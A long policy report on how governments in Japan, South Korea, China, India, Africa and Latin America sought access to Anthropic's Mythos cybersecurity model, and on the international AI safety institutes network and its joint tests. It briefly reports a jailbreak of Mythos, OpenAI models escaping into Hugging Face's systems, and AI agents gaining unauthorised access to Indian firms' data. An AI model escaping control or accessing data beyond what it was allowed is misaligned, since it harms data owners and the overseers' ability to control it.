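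Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that access would come in about two weeks, but it took three. On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions could use Mythos Preview, as the two finance ministries had agreed. She declined to name the banks because they had private contracts with Anthropic, but described the company as private "at least in principle, even if the government is taking a leading role", apparently meaning the American government. Her remarks are in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

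Katayama's account suggests that Washington was already influencing foreign access ten days before the export directive. Anthropic said it chose partners by how many people an attack on their software could harm, and Japan's biggest banks might well have qualified on that basis. But Treasury Secretary Bessent could predict the date, and Katayama coordinated her announcement with it, so both were clearly involved in the process. Katayama may have overstated her ministry's part in the success. Even so, a country without a minister who regularly met Bessent would have struggled to gain access this way.

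In late May, OpenAI also gave major Japanese banks an alternative to Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Kyodo's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. Japan's cybersecurity minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, nevertheless called the Mythos decision a significant step and linked it to Anthropic's expansion to "like-minded countries".

### How South Korea obtained it

In South Korea, the pressure for access was public from the start. In April, Lee Haemin, a member of parliament, complained that Britain had access through AISI while South Korea, which wanted to be one of the world's top three AI powers, had none (Asia Business Daily, *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*). The science ministry and the Korean safety institute discussed Mythos with Anthropic in May (Asia Business Daily, *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues*).

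On 3 June the ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which handles cyberattacks, had joined Project Glasswing. Reuters reported that major Korean companies had joined too.

| Organisation | Access to Mythos in early June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Japanese government | Ministers confirmed it, without listing agencies |
| Japanese banks | Ministers confirmed it for some; a source expected MUFG to be one |
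| KISA | The science ministry confirmed it |
| Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom | Reported in the press, without official confirmation of the names |

Samsung and SK Hynix had also invested in Anthropic's latest funding round as infrastructure partners, according to The Korea Times (2026). Both make memory chips that AI companies need. There is no evidence that the investment bought them access, and they could have been selected because their products are used worldwide. But few companies outside the United States had as much to offer Anthropic.

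*The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* reported that the export directive followed a dispute over Anthropic's decision to give SK Telecom access to Mythos through the programme. Unnamed people said American officials were worried about SK Telecom's alleged ties to China. This would help explain why Lutnick's letter warned about foreign military intelligence when the reported safety problem was a jailbreak. The allegation does not show that SK Telecom passed anything to China, and the jailbreak could still have been the immediate cause of the directive.

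South Korea's access was therefore in doubt within ten days. SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* reported that the government was assessing the situation. The directive named Mythos 5, but KISA had expected Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether Korean users lost a model they were already running or only the newer one. Neither South Korea nor Japan had access to Mythos 5.1 when it launched in September.

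The interruption strengthened the case in Seoul for a Korean alternative. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reported calls for the country to use its position in the chip industry as leverage and develop its own models. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a Korean cybersecurity model by the end of the year, made by training an existing model on security data. He admitted the country's current models were not good enough to meet the threat, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (2026).

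A larger programme, with 4.7 trillion won to build a frontier model, is due to start in March 2027, almost a year after Anthropic announced Mythos (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). By then open-weight models will probably have hacking capabilities similar to those of Mythos, so the programme's main value would be protection from the next interruption.

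Japan's draft revised AI plan, prompted partly by models like Mythos, calls for closer cooperation with foreign governments and developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

### Who tests models in China

China's nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Geopolitechs reported that several Chinese research institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In Chinese it is called a research network, which is a better description. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a Tsinghua University institute organised its first summit event, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). CnAISDA is not known to have tested a frontier model under its own name.

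CnAISDA was created partly to give foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that China had never been in the Network and presented CnAISDA as a bid for a seat. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) thought it could shape discussion of frontier risks in China and abroad, but expected substantial difficulties at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise said it had leading experts but doubted that they could easily turn their ambitions into influence.

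The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, holds most of the power to inspect models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. During an inspection, a company must explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and give officials technical help. That is more than AISI can demand from any developer. But the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, and they focus heavily on what a chatbot tells its users. It is unclear how thoroughly the authorities test a model's ability to hack or help make weapons.

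A national standards committee, TC260, supplies much of the technical detail. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* sorts risks by where they arise, from a system's design to its maintenance, and recommends measures for developers, users and government agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that updating the framework lets the regulator keep its influence without writing new binding laws. Beijing also has a new Data & AI Security Testing Center. The Beijing government announced its opening in March (*Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026). Concordia AI (2025) counted 17 companies that had endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments.

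### Testing Chinese models from abroad

Foreign institutes can test many of the leading Chinese models without permission because their developers publish the weights. The AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way and found a lag of four to seven months in their hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute can run such a model on its own computers, remove its safeguards and repeat the test as often as it likes. Japan's institute could do the same without a memorandum with the developer if it had the staff and equipment.

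Chinese institutes have no such access to the best American models, which are closed. Anthropic also bars Chinese-controlled companies from using its services. So Western governments can probably learn more about China's leading models than Chinese researchers can about America's.

Downloading a model still has serious limits as a substitute for cooperation, because attackers can get the model on the same day as testers, and the weights do not reveal what happened during training or what else the company has built. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking capabilities, and a company might never release the weights of a later model it considers more dangerous. Foreign testers would then need the developer's permission, as they already do for Mythos.

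### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had supported putting AI on the agenda because Chinese models would soon be able to find the kinds of flaws that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found. It accepted there were good reasons to be sceptical of official talks, but argued that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen could be misused anywhere.

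Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the two governments planned their first session for mid-September, with Bessent leading the talks. These would be the two countries' first official talks devoted entirely to AI in Trump's second term. Asia Times (2026) expected the leaders to discuss frontier risks and intellectual property. Intellectual property is an awkward subject for safety cooperation because American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by training on those models' answers.

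Outside experts had more specific proposals. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the two sides to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share research. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described experts who wanted countries to share early warnings and incident reports before a catastrophe. But Tsinghua CISS observed that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. It cited the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems as a reason for the two countries to keep talking.

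After Trump and Xi met again in September, the US announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is unclear what counts as an incident, who must report one, or whether either government has used the channel. Without a duty to report, the channel would help mainly when the country with the problem wanted the other to know. That could still be valuable if the other country might otherwise mistake an escaped AI agent's actions for a deliberate attack.

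The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Nothing made public so far gives either country's testers access to the other's models.

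### What the Network loses without China

China's absence from the Network hinders common testing methods more than early access to Chinese models, since members are not obliged to give each other access to anything. The Network's guidance on running and reporting tests is meant to make results comparable, but the institutes that write it have no formal way to learn how Chinese testers work or to persuade them to adopt the same practices. If a Chinese laboratory reported that a model could help make a biological weapon, foreign scientists might spend valuable time working out what the test had measured.

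The security reasons for keeping China out of the Network are strongest for sensitive findings. A detailed account of how a model made a weapon or broke into a computer system could help a hostile government do the same. China also requires companies to report software flaws to a ministry within two days, so information shared for repairs could reach people who plan attacks. The American centre also says it uses the Network to counter authoritarian influence, which would be difficult if a Chinese delegation took part.

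These reasons are much weaker for guidance that the Network publishes anyway. CnAISDA or a Chinese university could attend technical meetings as an observer without seeing what members exchange privately. The more serious drawback might be political, since the United States supplied the draft on which the Network based its first guidance and might contribute less if China joined. CnAISDA would also be a limited partner, because it can explain what Chinese scientists think but cannot make commitments for the regulator that inspects Chinese models.

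## India and African states

India, like China, is outside the Network. It has no frontier developer, but it has more than 1.4 billion people and a software industry with customers worldwide. It bargained with Anthropic and the US government for access to Mythos, and by November 2026 its cybersecurity agency was testing the model. No African organisation is publicly known to have received it. Kenya is a member of the Network, though, and its researchers write test tasks that other members run.

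### India's unfinished institute

India's IT ministry announced a safety institute in January 2025, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The ministry chose a hub-and-spoke design. A hub inside the government's IndiaAI Mission assigns research tasks, and each partner university, company or laboratory sets up a "cell" to carry them out. IndiaAI invited partners to apply between May and July 2025. The institute's mandate covers Indian testing tools and benchmarks, guidelines, training, and preparation for the next generation of AI, but does not mention testing foreign models before release.

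Nearly two years after it was announced, the institute was still not operating. The ministry advertised for a director only in May 2026. The Star counted India among the countries with an institute that month, although it had only been announced. In October Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution", according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026). In the same article Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that the world's most populous country had not produced a single AI safety benchmark.

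Rudra Chaudhuri, who works for an initiative of the Indian think tank ORF, explains why the delay matters in the Hindustan Times article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. No Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models that companies release to Indian users. The armed forces have nobody independent to check a system that might one day inform decisions about using force. India also takes part in most of the forums now writing AI standards, but Chaudhuri thinks it has little influence there without test results to support its positions. The Network's history supports this last point, since the American centre shaped the first guidance largely by bringing a draft.

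India attended the Seoul summit that led to the Network, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. India's unfinished institute doesn't explain why it has stayed out of the Network, because Kenya joined without a dedicated institute. In October Shrivastava said that the United States and China should not settle safety rules between themselves, and that India should take part as one of the leaders of the Global South. But India's own policy work is running late. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, but in early December the ministry attributed a delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

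### Seven months of bargaining for Mythos

Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which owns the payment service Paytm, were asking for access to the model so they could test their own systems with it. That month the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called a meeting about the threat to banks and told banks to hire the best security specialists available. Kumar's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (2026) reported that by 29 April the government was talking to both Washington and Anthropic about "equitable" access.

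Officials also asked Anthropic to host its Claude models inside India, because they thought banks and telecoms networks should not rely on computers in a foreign jurisdiction, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026). Anthropic does not appear to have agreed to this for Mythos.

The first request seemed to succeed in early June, when India appeared on the Financial Times' list of Glasswing countries. Raj, in *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI model and why India's inclusion matters?*, pointed out that India belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes. The Indian Express named four government bodies that it understood to have received access:

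- CERT-In, the national computer emergency team
- NCIIPC, which protects critical infrastructure such as power stations
- I4C, the home ministry's cybercrime centre
- the telecoms department's Digital Intelligence Platform, which coordinates fraud prevention

CERT-In and NCIIPC had asked for the model themselves. Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* reports that Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, had also met Anthropic, and that some IT companies may have received limited access if they formed small teams of AI researchers. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) cites sources who put the number of Indian organisations with access in single figures.

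These organisations had little time to use it. The agencies lost their access when the US restricted foreign users on 12 June, according to *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* (Aryan, 2026). Some may never have started using it, because Anthropic required each new partner to pass security checks first. The Indian Express later said CERT-In had only been "in contention" for access in June.

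S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, asked Washington for protection against abrupt cut-offs. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) records that he received an assurance in late June, but it did not quickly restore access to Mythos. The Commerce Department lifted its directive on 30 June, yet three days later Krishnan was still negotiating with "American counterparts" over Glasswing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). On 13 July he said a formal process was being negotiated and called American export restrictions a hurdle, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). The licence requirement for Mythos had ended by then, so American consent seems to have mattered in practice even when the law no longer required it.

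In November, *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, in The Indian Express, reported that CERT-In had recently gained access to Mythos. Neither CERT-In nor Anthropic has said which version it was, or whether Anthropic's October decision to take applications led to this access. CERT-In was running only small experiments because it did not want to expose sensitive government and infrastructure data to a model on someone else's servers.

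That caution is understandable, because the Financial Times had reported in June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive hacking. CERT-In had also recently disclosed that AI agents, which The Indian Express traced to Anthropic and OpenAI, had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' data. But the caution means access may do little for the systems India most wants to protect, unless Anthropic lets the agency run the model on Indian government computers.

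### Access or independence

Some Indians had argued from the start that the government was asking for the wrong thing. An opinion article in The Indian Express warned in April that a change in US foreign policy could take away any defence built on Mythos, which is roughly what happened in June. The writer wanted India to rely instead on open-weight models and open-source software, which Indian engineers can modify and run locally.

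The article also cited Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argued that makers of older commercial software relied partly on keeping their source code secret, but AI models can now analyse the finished program without it. This helps attackers, while customers still have to wait for the maker to fix the flaws. Defenders benefit more with open-source software because anyone can inspect and repair the code.

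*Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) proposed a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States. India received an American assurance in June but still waited until the autumn for the model, which counts against relying on such an arrangement. A corridor would help only if it bound Washington to something more definite than that assurance. According to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026), the debate widened after the June directive from building national models to whether banks, telecoms companies and public agencies could keep working if a foreign model became unavailable.

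Homeland Security News Wire's *The Making of a Mythos* (2026) pointed out that Mythos finds weaknesses that already exist, and urged India to update or replace the legacy systems in its critical infrastructure. This would take longer than signing up for access to a model, but would protect India whichever model an attacker used.

The government sought access to restricted models while also pursuing open ones. CERT-In set up a closed environment, which it called a war room, where staff use models other than the restricted ones to look for flaws and practise repairing them. By July it was checking the systems of large public-sector companies, according to Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate*.

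Krishnan estimated that the substitutes had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capability, but he also gave that figure as the share of the testing work that existing models could do. These are different claims, and the ministry has not published a method for either. How close a substitute comes to Mythos appears to depend on the task. In the American centre's June results, the open-weight GLM-5.2 reached 60 per cent of Mythos Preview's score on hacking puzzles but only 37 per cent on building exploits. CERT-In mainly wants to find and repair flaws, so Krishnan's estimate may be reasonable for its purposes.

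Choosing open-weight models often means using Chinese ones. In November Sarvam, which has government support to build an Indian model, began offering access to DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, as well as Google's Gemma. *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026) reports that Krishnan defended Sarvam against critics and said the government was using some of these services itself. A Chinese company could stop publishing new models, but it could not switch off one already running on Indian computers. India would still have to test such models for hidden faults. That work would also fall to the institute, which India has not finished setting up.

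### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

India has also backed a group that does not depend on government institutes. Research and civil society organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026, at India's AI summit in Delhi. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) names the founding partners as Digital Futures Lab, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Other organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America have joined them.

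Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own institutes soon. She thought civil society groups could fill part of the gap because they see how AI works in hospitals, courts and government offices. The network planned five projects for its first year:

| Project | Partners named at the launch | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
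| Languages | Collective Intelligence Project, among others | Benchmarks for AI in several languages |
| Gender and safety | GXD Hub, Global Center on AI Governance | A classification of harms, for use in a database of incidents |
| Procurement | None | Guidance for governments that buy AI |
| Evaluation methods | ITS Rio | Methods suited to the Global South, applied to effects on jobs |
| Health information | None | Evidence on whether AI tools help doctors and other clinicians |

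Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a failure that such work might catch. In Malawi, a pregnant woman whose waters have broken may use words that translate literally as "I have thrown away water". A health chatbot that relied on the English translation could miss the emergency. Researchers can find this kind of failure in a product already on sale, so the network can do useful work without pre-deployment access.

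The network still needs money, people and computers. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, welcomed it at the launch but said that researchers in poorer countries lacked red-teaming skills and computing power, and mostly had to test models from the outside. Abhishek Singh, who leads the IndiaAI Mission, promised "all necessary support" without naming a sum. The network's budget is not publicly known. By December 2026 none of its five projects was known to have published results, though the first year does not end until February 2027.

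The network might gain some influence over companies through another agreement from the Delhi summit, in which developers promised to share data on how people use their models and to measure performance in more languages. Singh wanted the network to help carry out those promises. The usage data would be valuable to researchers, who cannot otherwise see how millions of people use a chatbot. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried that several AI safety networks, including others in Africa and China, were starting at once and might duplicate each other's work.

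### Kenya's seat in the Network

Kenya became a member of the intergovernmental Network in 2024, although it had not signed the Seoul statement. The founders gave no detailed public explanation. Kenya's active diplomacy probably helped. Thigo had served on the UN's advisory board on AI since 2023, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. The founders may also have wanted an African member in a group of mostly rich countries.

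It is unclear whether Kenya has an institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* said in August 2025 that no African country had one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) refers to "Kenya's AI Safety Institute" taking part in a joint test in 2025, though Adan and Wiaterek had also worked on the earlier paper. Most likely, a team of Kenyan researchers represents the country in the Network without being a separate organisation.

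The role of Kenya's team has grown over the Network's three published joint tests, starting with data annotation. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test material into Kiswahili, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. The report lists Kenyan staff among its co-authors. But Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

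Adan and colleagues argue that this division matters because an evaluator needs two kinds of authority. One is control over the design of a test, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. The other is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test requires. Combining them gives four arrangements:

| Who designs the test | Evaluator controls the resources, at least partly | Others control the resources |
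|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Constrained independence, as with the African company Lelapa AI | Dependent innovation, as with AfroBench, a set of tests for African languages |
| Mostly others | Execution without design, as with the EU AI Office in the joint tests | Extractive collaboration, as with Kenya |

The researchers also examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. Groups that designed their own tests but did not control the resources were at most partially independent. If a company ends its free computing credits, for example, the group cannot repeat its test on the next model.

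"Extractive" is a harsh word for work that gave Kenyan researchers co-authorship and increasing influence over the tasks. The study also relies on documents, so Kenya may have run models without anyone recording it. Part of the imbalance comes from how the Network organises its tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and other members had smaller roles too, although Canada or France could more easily pay to repeat a test at home.

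Kenya has since looked for help outside the Network. On 22 September 2026 it signed a declaration with Anthropic on skills, research, safety, evaluation and public services. Thigo said it would strengthen Kenya's ability to help evaluate frontier models, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026). But *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the two sides announced no funding, computing power, tools or timetable. India, which has no seat in the Network, was testing Mythos within two months of that signing. Kenya is not known to have requested or received the model.

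### Gorsky's two locks

In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, a paper for a conference in Addis Ababa in June, Gorsky (2026) describes two obstacles for African defenders. The first is that Anthropic and the US government decide who may use Mythos, and no Kenyan or South African policy can change their decision. The second is that much of the equipment in African networks is Chinese. Huawei built an estimated 70 per cent of the continent's 4G networks, and ZTE is important in Ethiopia and elsewhere. Anthropic's rules bar Chinese companies from using its models, so neither the African operator nor the Chinese manufacturer can use Mythos to search that equipment for vulnerabilities.

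Gorsky does not blame African governments for choosing these suppliers. In the 2010s Chinese companies offered competitive equipment, quick construction and loans that Western rivals would not match. Nobody could have known that an American AI model would later make the supplier's nationality matter for defence.

Africa also has few cybersecurity specialists. In 2023 Nigeria had 8,352 and South Africa 57,269, compared with 482,985 in the United States. Training more people or building data centres takes years, while Anthropic expected other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Gorsky therefore recommends three steps that governments could start at once: joining international arrangements for sharing information about threats, adopting safety rules that European institutions have already written, and negotiating with AI companies.

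The paper mistakenly places the first access to Mythos in autumn 2025, but Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026. Counting 6 to 12 months from April puts the deadline between October 2026 and April 2027, rather than between spring and autumn 2026. If AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag is right, African governments had only a little more time than Gorsky thought.

The claim that no African organisation has Mythos is also less certain than the paper suggests. Gorsky lists nine American companies, NATO and ENISA, but Anthropic had about 200 partners, most of them unnamed. Reports of the participating countries, such as Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), do not mention an African one, so the claim was probably right in June. But four months later Anthropic opened the programme to applications, and an African bank or security firm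 could have joined since without any public record.

India negotiated access despite being outside the main Western alliances, which raises a different problem for Gorsky's argument that outsiders cannot negotiate their way into a circle of American firms and allied governments. The paper's third recommendation, to open talks with the companies, also makes sense only if outsiders can sometimes negotiate access. Few African states could offer Anthropic anything like the Indian market, though a joint approach through the African Union might be more effective than 55 separate ones.

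Huawei cannot use Mythos, but this second restriction is weaker than it sounds because Huawei can use strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. An African operator with access to a good model could also examine the software in its own Huawei equipment if its contract allowed, but it would usually need Huawei to supply the fix.

Mosk's comparison of Chinese firms with Glasswing's partners provides little evidence about mobile networks, because so many of the Chinese firms' flaws were in home and office routers. Nobody has measured whether African telecoms operators suffered more attacks because their suppliers lacked Mythos.

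Sharing information about threats looks like the most useful of the three recommendations for a small state, because it does not require Anthropic's consent. Interpol has already coordinated African police operations against online fraud within months. Adopting European safety rules might improve how governments buy and use AI, but it would not reveal flaws in a phone network.

### An African institute

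*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by 25 researchers, proposed an African AI Safety Institute as part of a five-point plan. The other points were a policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable first, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security. The researchers found that only 26.8 per cent of the states measured had taken any concrete action on AI's safety, accuracy or reliability. With a shared institute, most of them would not have to build their own.

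No agreed budget for the institute is publicly known. A budget of $10 million a year, the same as the American centre's, would be more than two thirds of the roughly $14 million that all African AI start-ups raised in the second quarter of 2025, according to Gorsky. Split evenly among the African Union's 55 members, it would come to about $180,000 each a year. Finding enough specialists and agreeing on a host country might be harder than raising the money.

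No continental institute was known to have opened by December 2026, but individual countries had begun smaller projects. In September Kenya said it would lead an African initiative on AI safety, focused particularly on children, and was working with Australia, Britain and others on a declaration, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*. Eswatini launched a standards centre in October. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that the centre aims to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly, protect consumers and reduce reliance on foreign assessments. These aims are closer to checking products than to testing what a frontier model can do.

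### Latin America

Latin America is even less represented in government testing than Africa. It has no member in the Network, and neither Brazil nor Chile is known to have an institute that tests frontier models. Kore and Dhawan described a Brazilian body as emerging in 2025, but little public evidence of it has appeared since. The region's main link to the work described here is ITS Rio, a private research organisation that can study released products but has no known early access to models.

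*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that Costa Rica's science minister said at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, that concentrating AI infrastructure in a few places also concentrates the evidence about its risks. Brazil has over 200 million people and a large banking industry, so it could probably bargain for access as India did, but no Latin American government is publicly known to have tried.

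## Whose risks are tested and written into governance documents

The Network's membership list shows which regions are missing from government testing, but not whether the harms that people there worry about go untested, or whether admitting more countries would change that. The Network's own tests, a set of audits from Latin America, and a study of African policy documents partly answer these questions.

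### What the institutes look for

The American and British institutes, which have early access to frontier models, concentrate on a few severe dangers, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. South Korea's institute also lists models that escape human oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add election interference to the list. They object that the institutes' mandates cover what a model might do in the future but leave out systems already in use, such as those that allocate welfare, score children's risk or guide farmers to credit.

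The objection is fair for the institutes with the best access, but it overlooks some work elsewhere. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology authority and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a challenge in which more than 350 people across nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's page on *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. South Korea's institute has evaluated dozens of models already on sale. An institute's location therefore seems to affect its agenda, at least where it has no unreleased models to test. But no institute in the Network is known to have audited software that selects which families a ministry should visit, which is a very different problem from a chatbot that repeats a stereotype.

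### Audits of welfare and hospital systems

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write for Eticas, an organisation that audits AI systems. They counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of AI systems over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published independent audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

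The paper's best evidence comes from a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system scores 3.9 million children on 280 variables and gives local offices a monthly list of those at highest risk. The developers wanted to find children whose rights were in danger, but they trained the model to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, because that was the outcome it could predict best. The system is therefore more likely to flag children who resemble the agency's past cases than children the agency has never noticed.

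The model's headline score of 0.94 out of 1 measured how well it ranked all the children, most of whom were never at risk. At the threshold for sending an alert, it caught 73 per cent of the children who were separated. Separation happens to about 3 children in 1,000, so in a city with 100,000 children the model would miss around 80 out of 300. The developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher risk scores. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, though its training data included nobody of that age.

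Eticas also audited Robot Laura, which warns staff in Brazilian hospitals that a patient may deteriorate. In 2,874 records from one hospital, 68 per cent of the system's warnings about men aged 18 to 39 were correct, compared with 39 per cent of its warnings about women of the same age. It was also more likely to miss young women in danger than young men in danger.

A test of whether a model can help build a weapon would not find any of these faults. Early access to Mythos would not have helped either, because the auditors needed a ministry's or a hospital's records. The concentration of frontier access in a few countries therefore does not explain the shortage of audits well.

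Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the shortage of independent evaluations in these regions to funding. Eticas did its evaluations with small teams and modest budgets, but each one happened only because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN body chose to pay for it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder of AI in these regions that requires an independent evaluation as a condition of its grants. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year dedicated to AI in international development, so a few changes to grant agreements could extend evaluation to a large share of the systems.

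The two authors have a stake in this proposal, since it would bring work to auditors and Galdon Clavell is president of the auditors' international association. Their comparison with rich countries is also weak. They compare published audits in the Global South with the 524 firms that sell AI assurance in Britain, but a count of firms does not measure how many British welfare systems have been audited. The faults they describe are still specific enough to take seriously.

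### The Network's three joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests. None of them used an unreleased model.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual benchmark | 14, in the multilingual benchmark | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in the language tests | 699 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks; a separate cyberattack strand | 10 | Singapore and Britain; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
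| July 2025 | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight, in the language tests | 156 agent tasks about fraud and data leaks; a separate cyberattack strand | 9 | Singapore and Britain; Australia, the EU, France and South Korea ran tests of their own |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says that the first exercise was meant to help members learn how to test together, and that they knew two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy. Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent on the mathematics problems, while the American institute scored the same model at 96.4 per cent. A government testing alone might have published the wrong score, but the teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score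 was 96.2 per cent.

The model also did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The testing method may explain part of that gap, because the American testers gave the model worked examples in English whatever the language of the question.

Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in each exercise, in 29 records. Singapore and Britain led all or part of all three exercises. Eight of the ten members ran a model at least once, while Kenya and Canada have no record of doing so. Canada's role looked much like Kenya's. It translated prompts, graded answers and wrote up the results for Farsi and Cantonese. Canada is rich, so poverty alone cannot explain who runs the models. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role.

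The choice of languages is the clearest sign that membership affects what the Network tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that the members wanted a mix of languages with plenty of training data and languages with little, and that the institutes had fluent staff for the ones they chose. Canada took on Cantonese, one of the ten languages people there speak most at home. Neither the February nor the July test covered Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Bengali. No Latin American or Arab country belongs to the Network, and neither does Bangladesh.

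However, a country's languages are sometimes tested even when the country is absent. The members tested Telugu in both exercises and Hindi in July without any Indian institute taking part. Whether a language is tested seems to depend on whether some member employs people who speak it, and recruiting a few Spanish speakers would be much easier than agreeing on new members.

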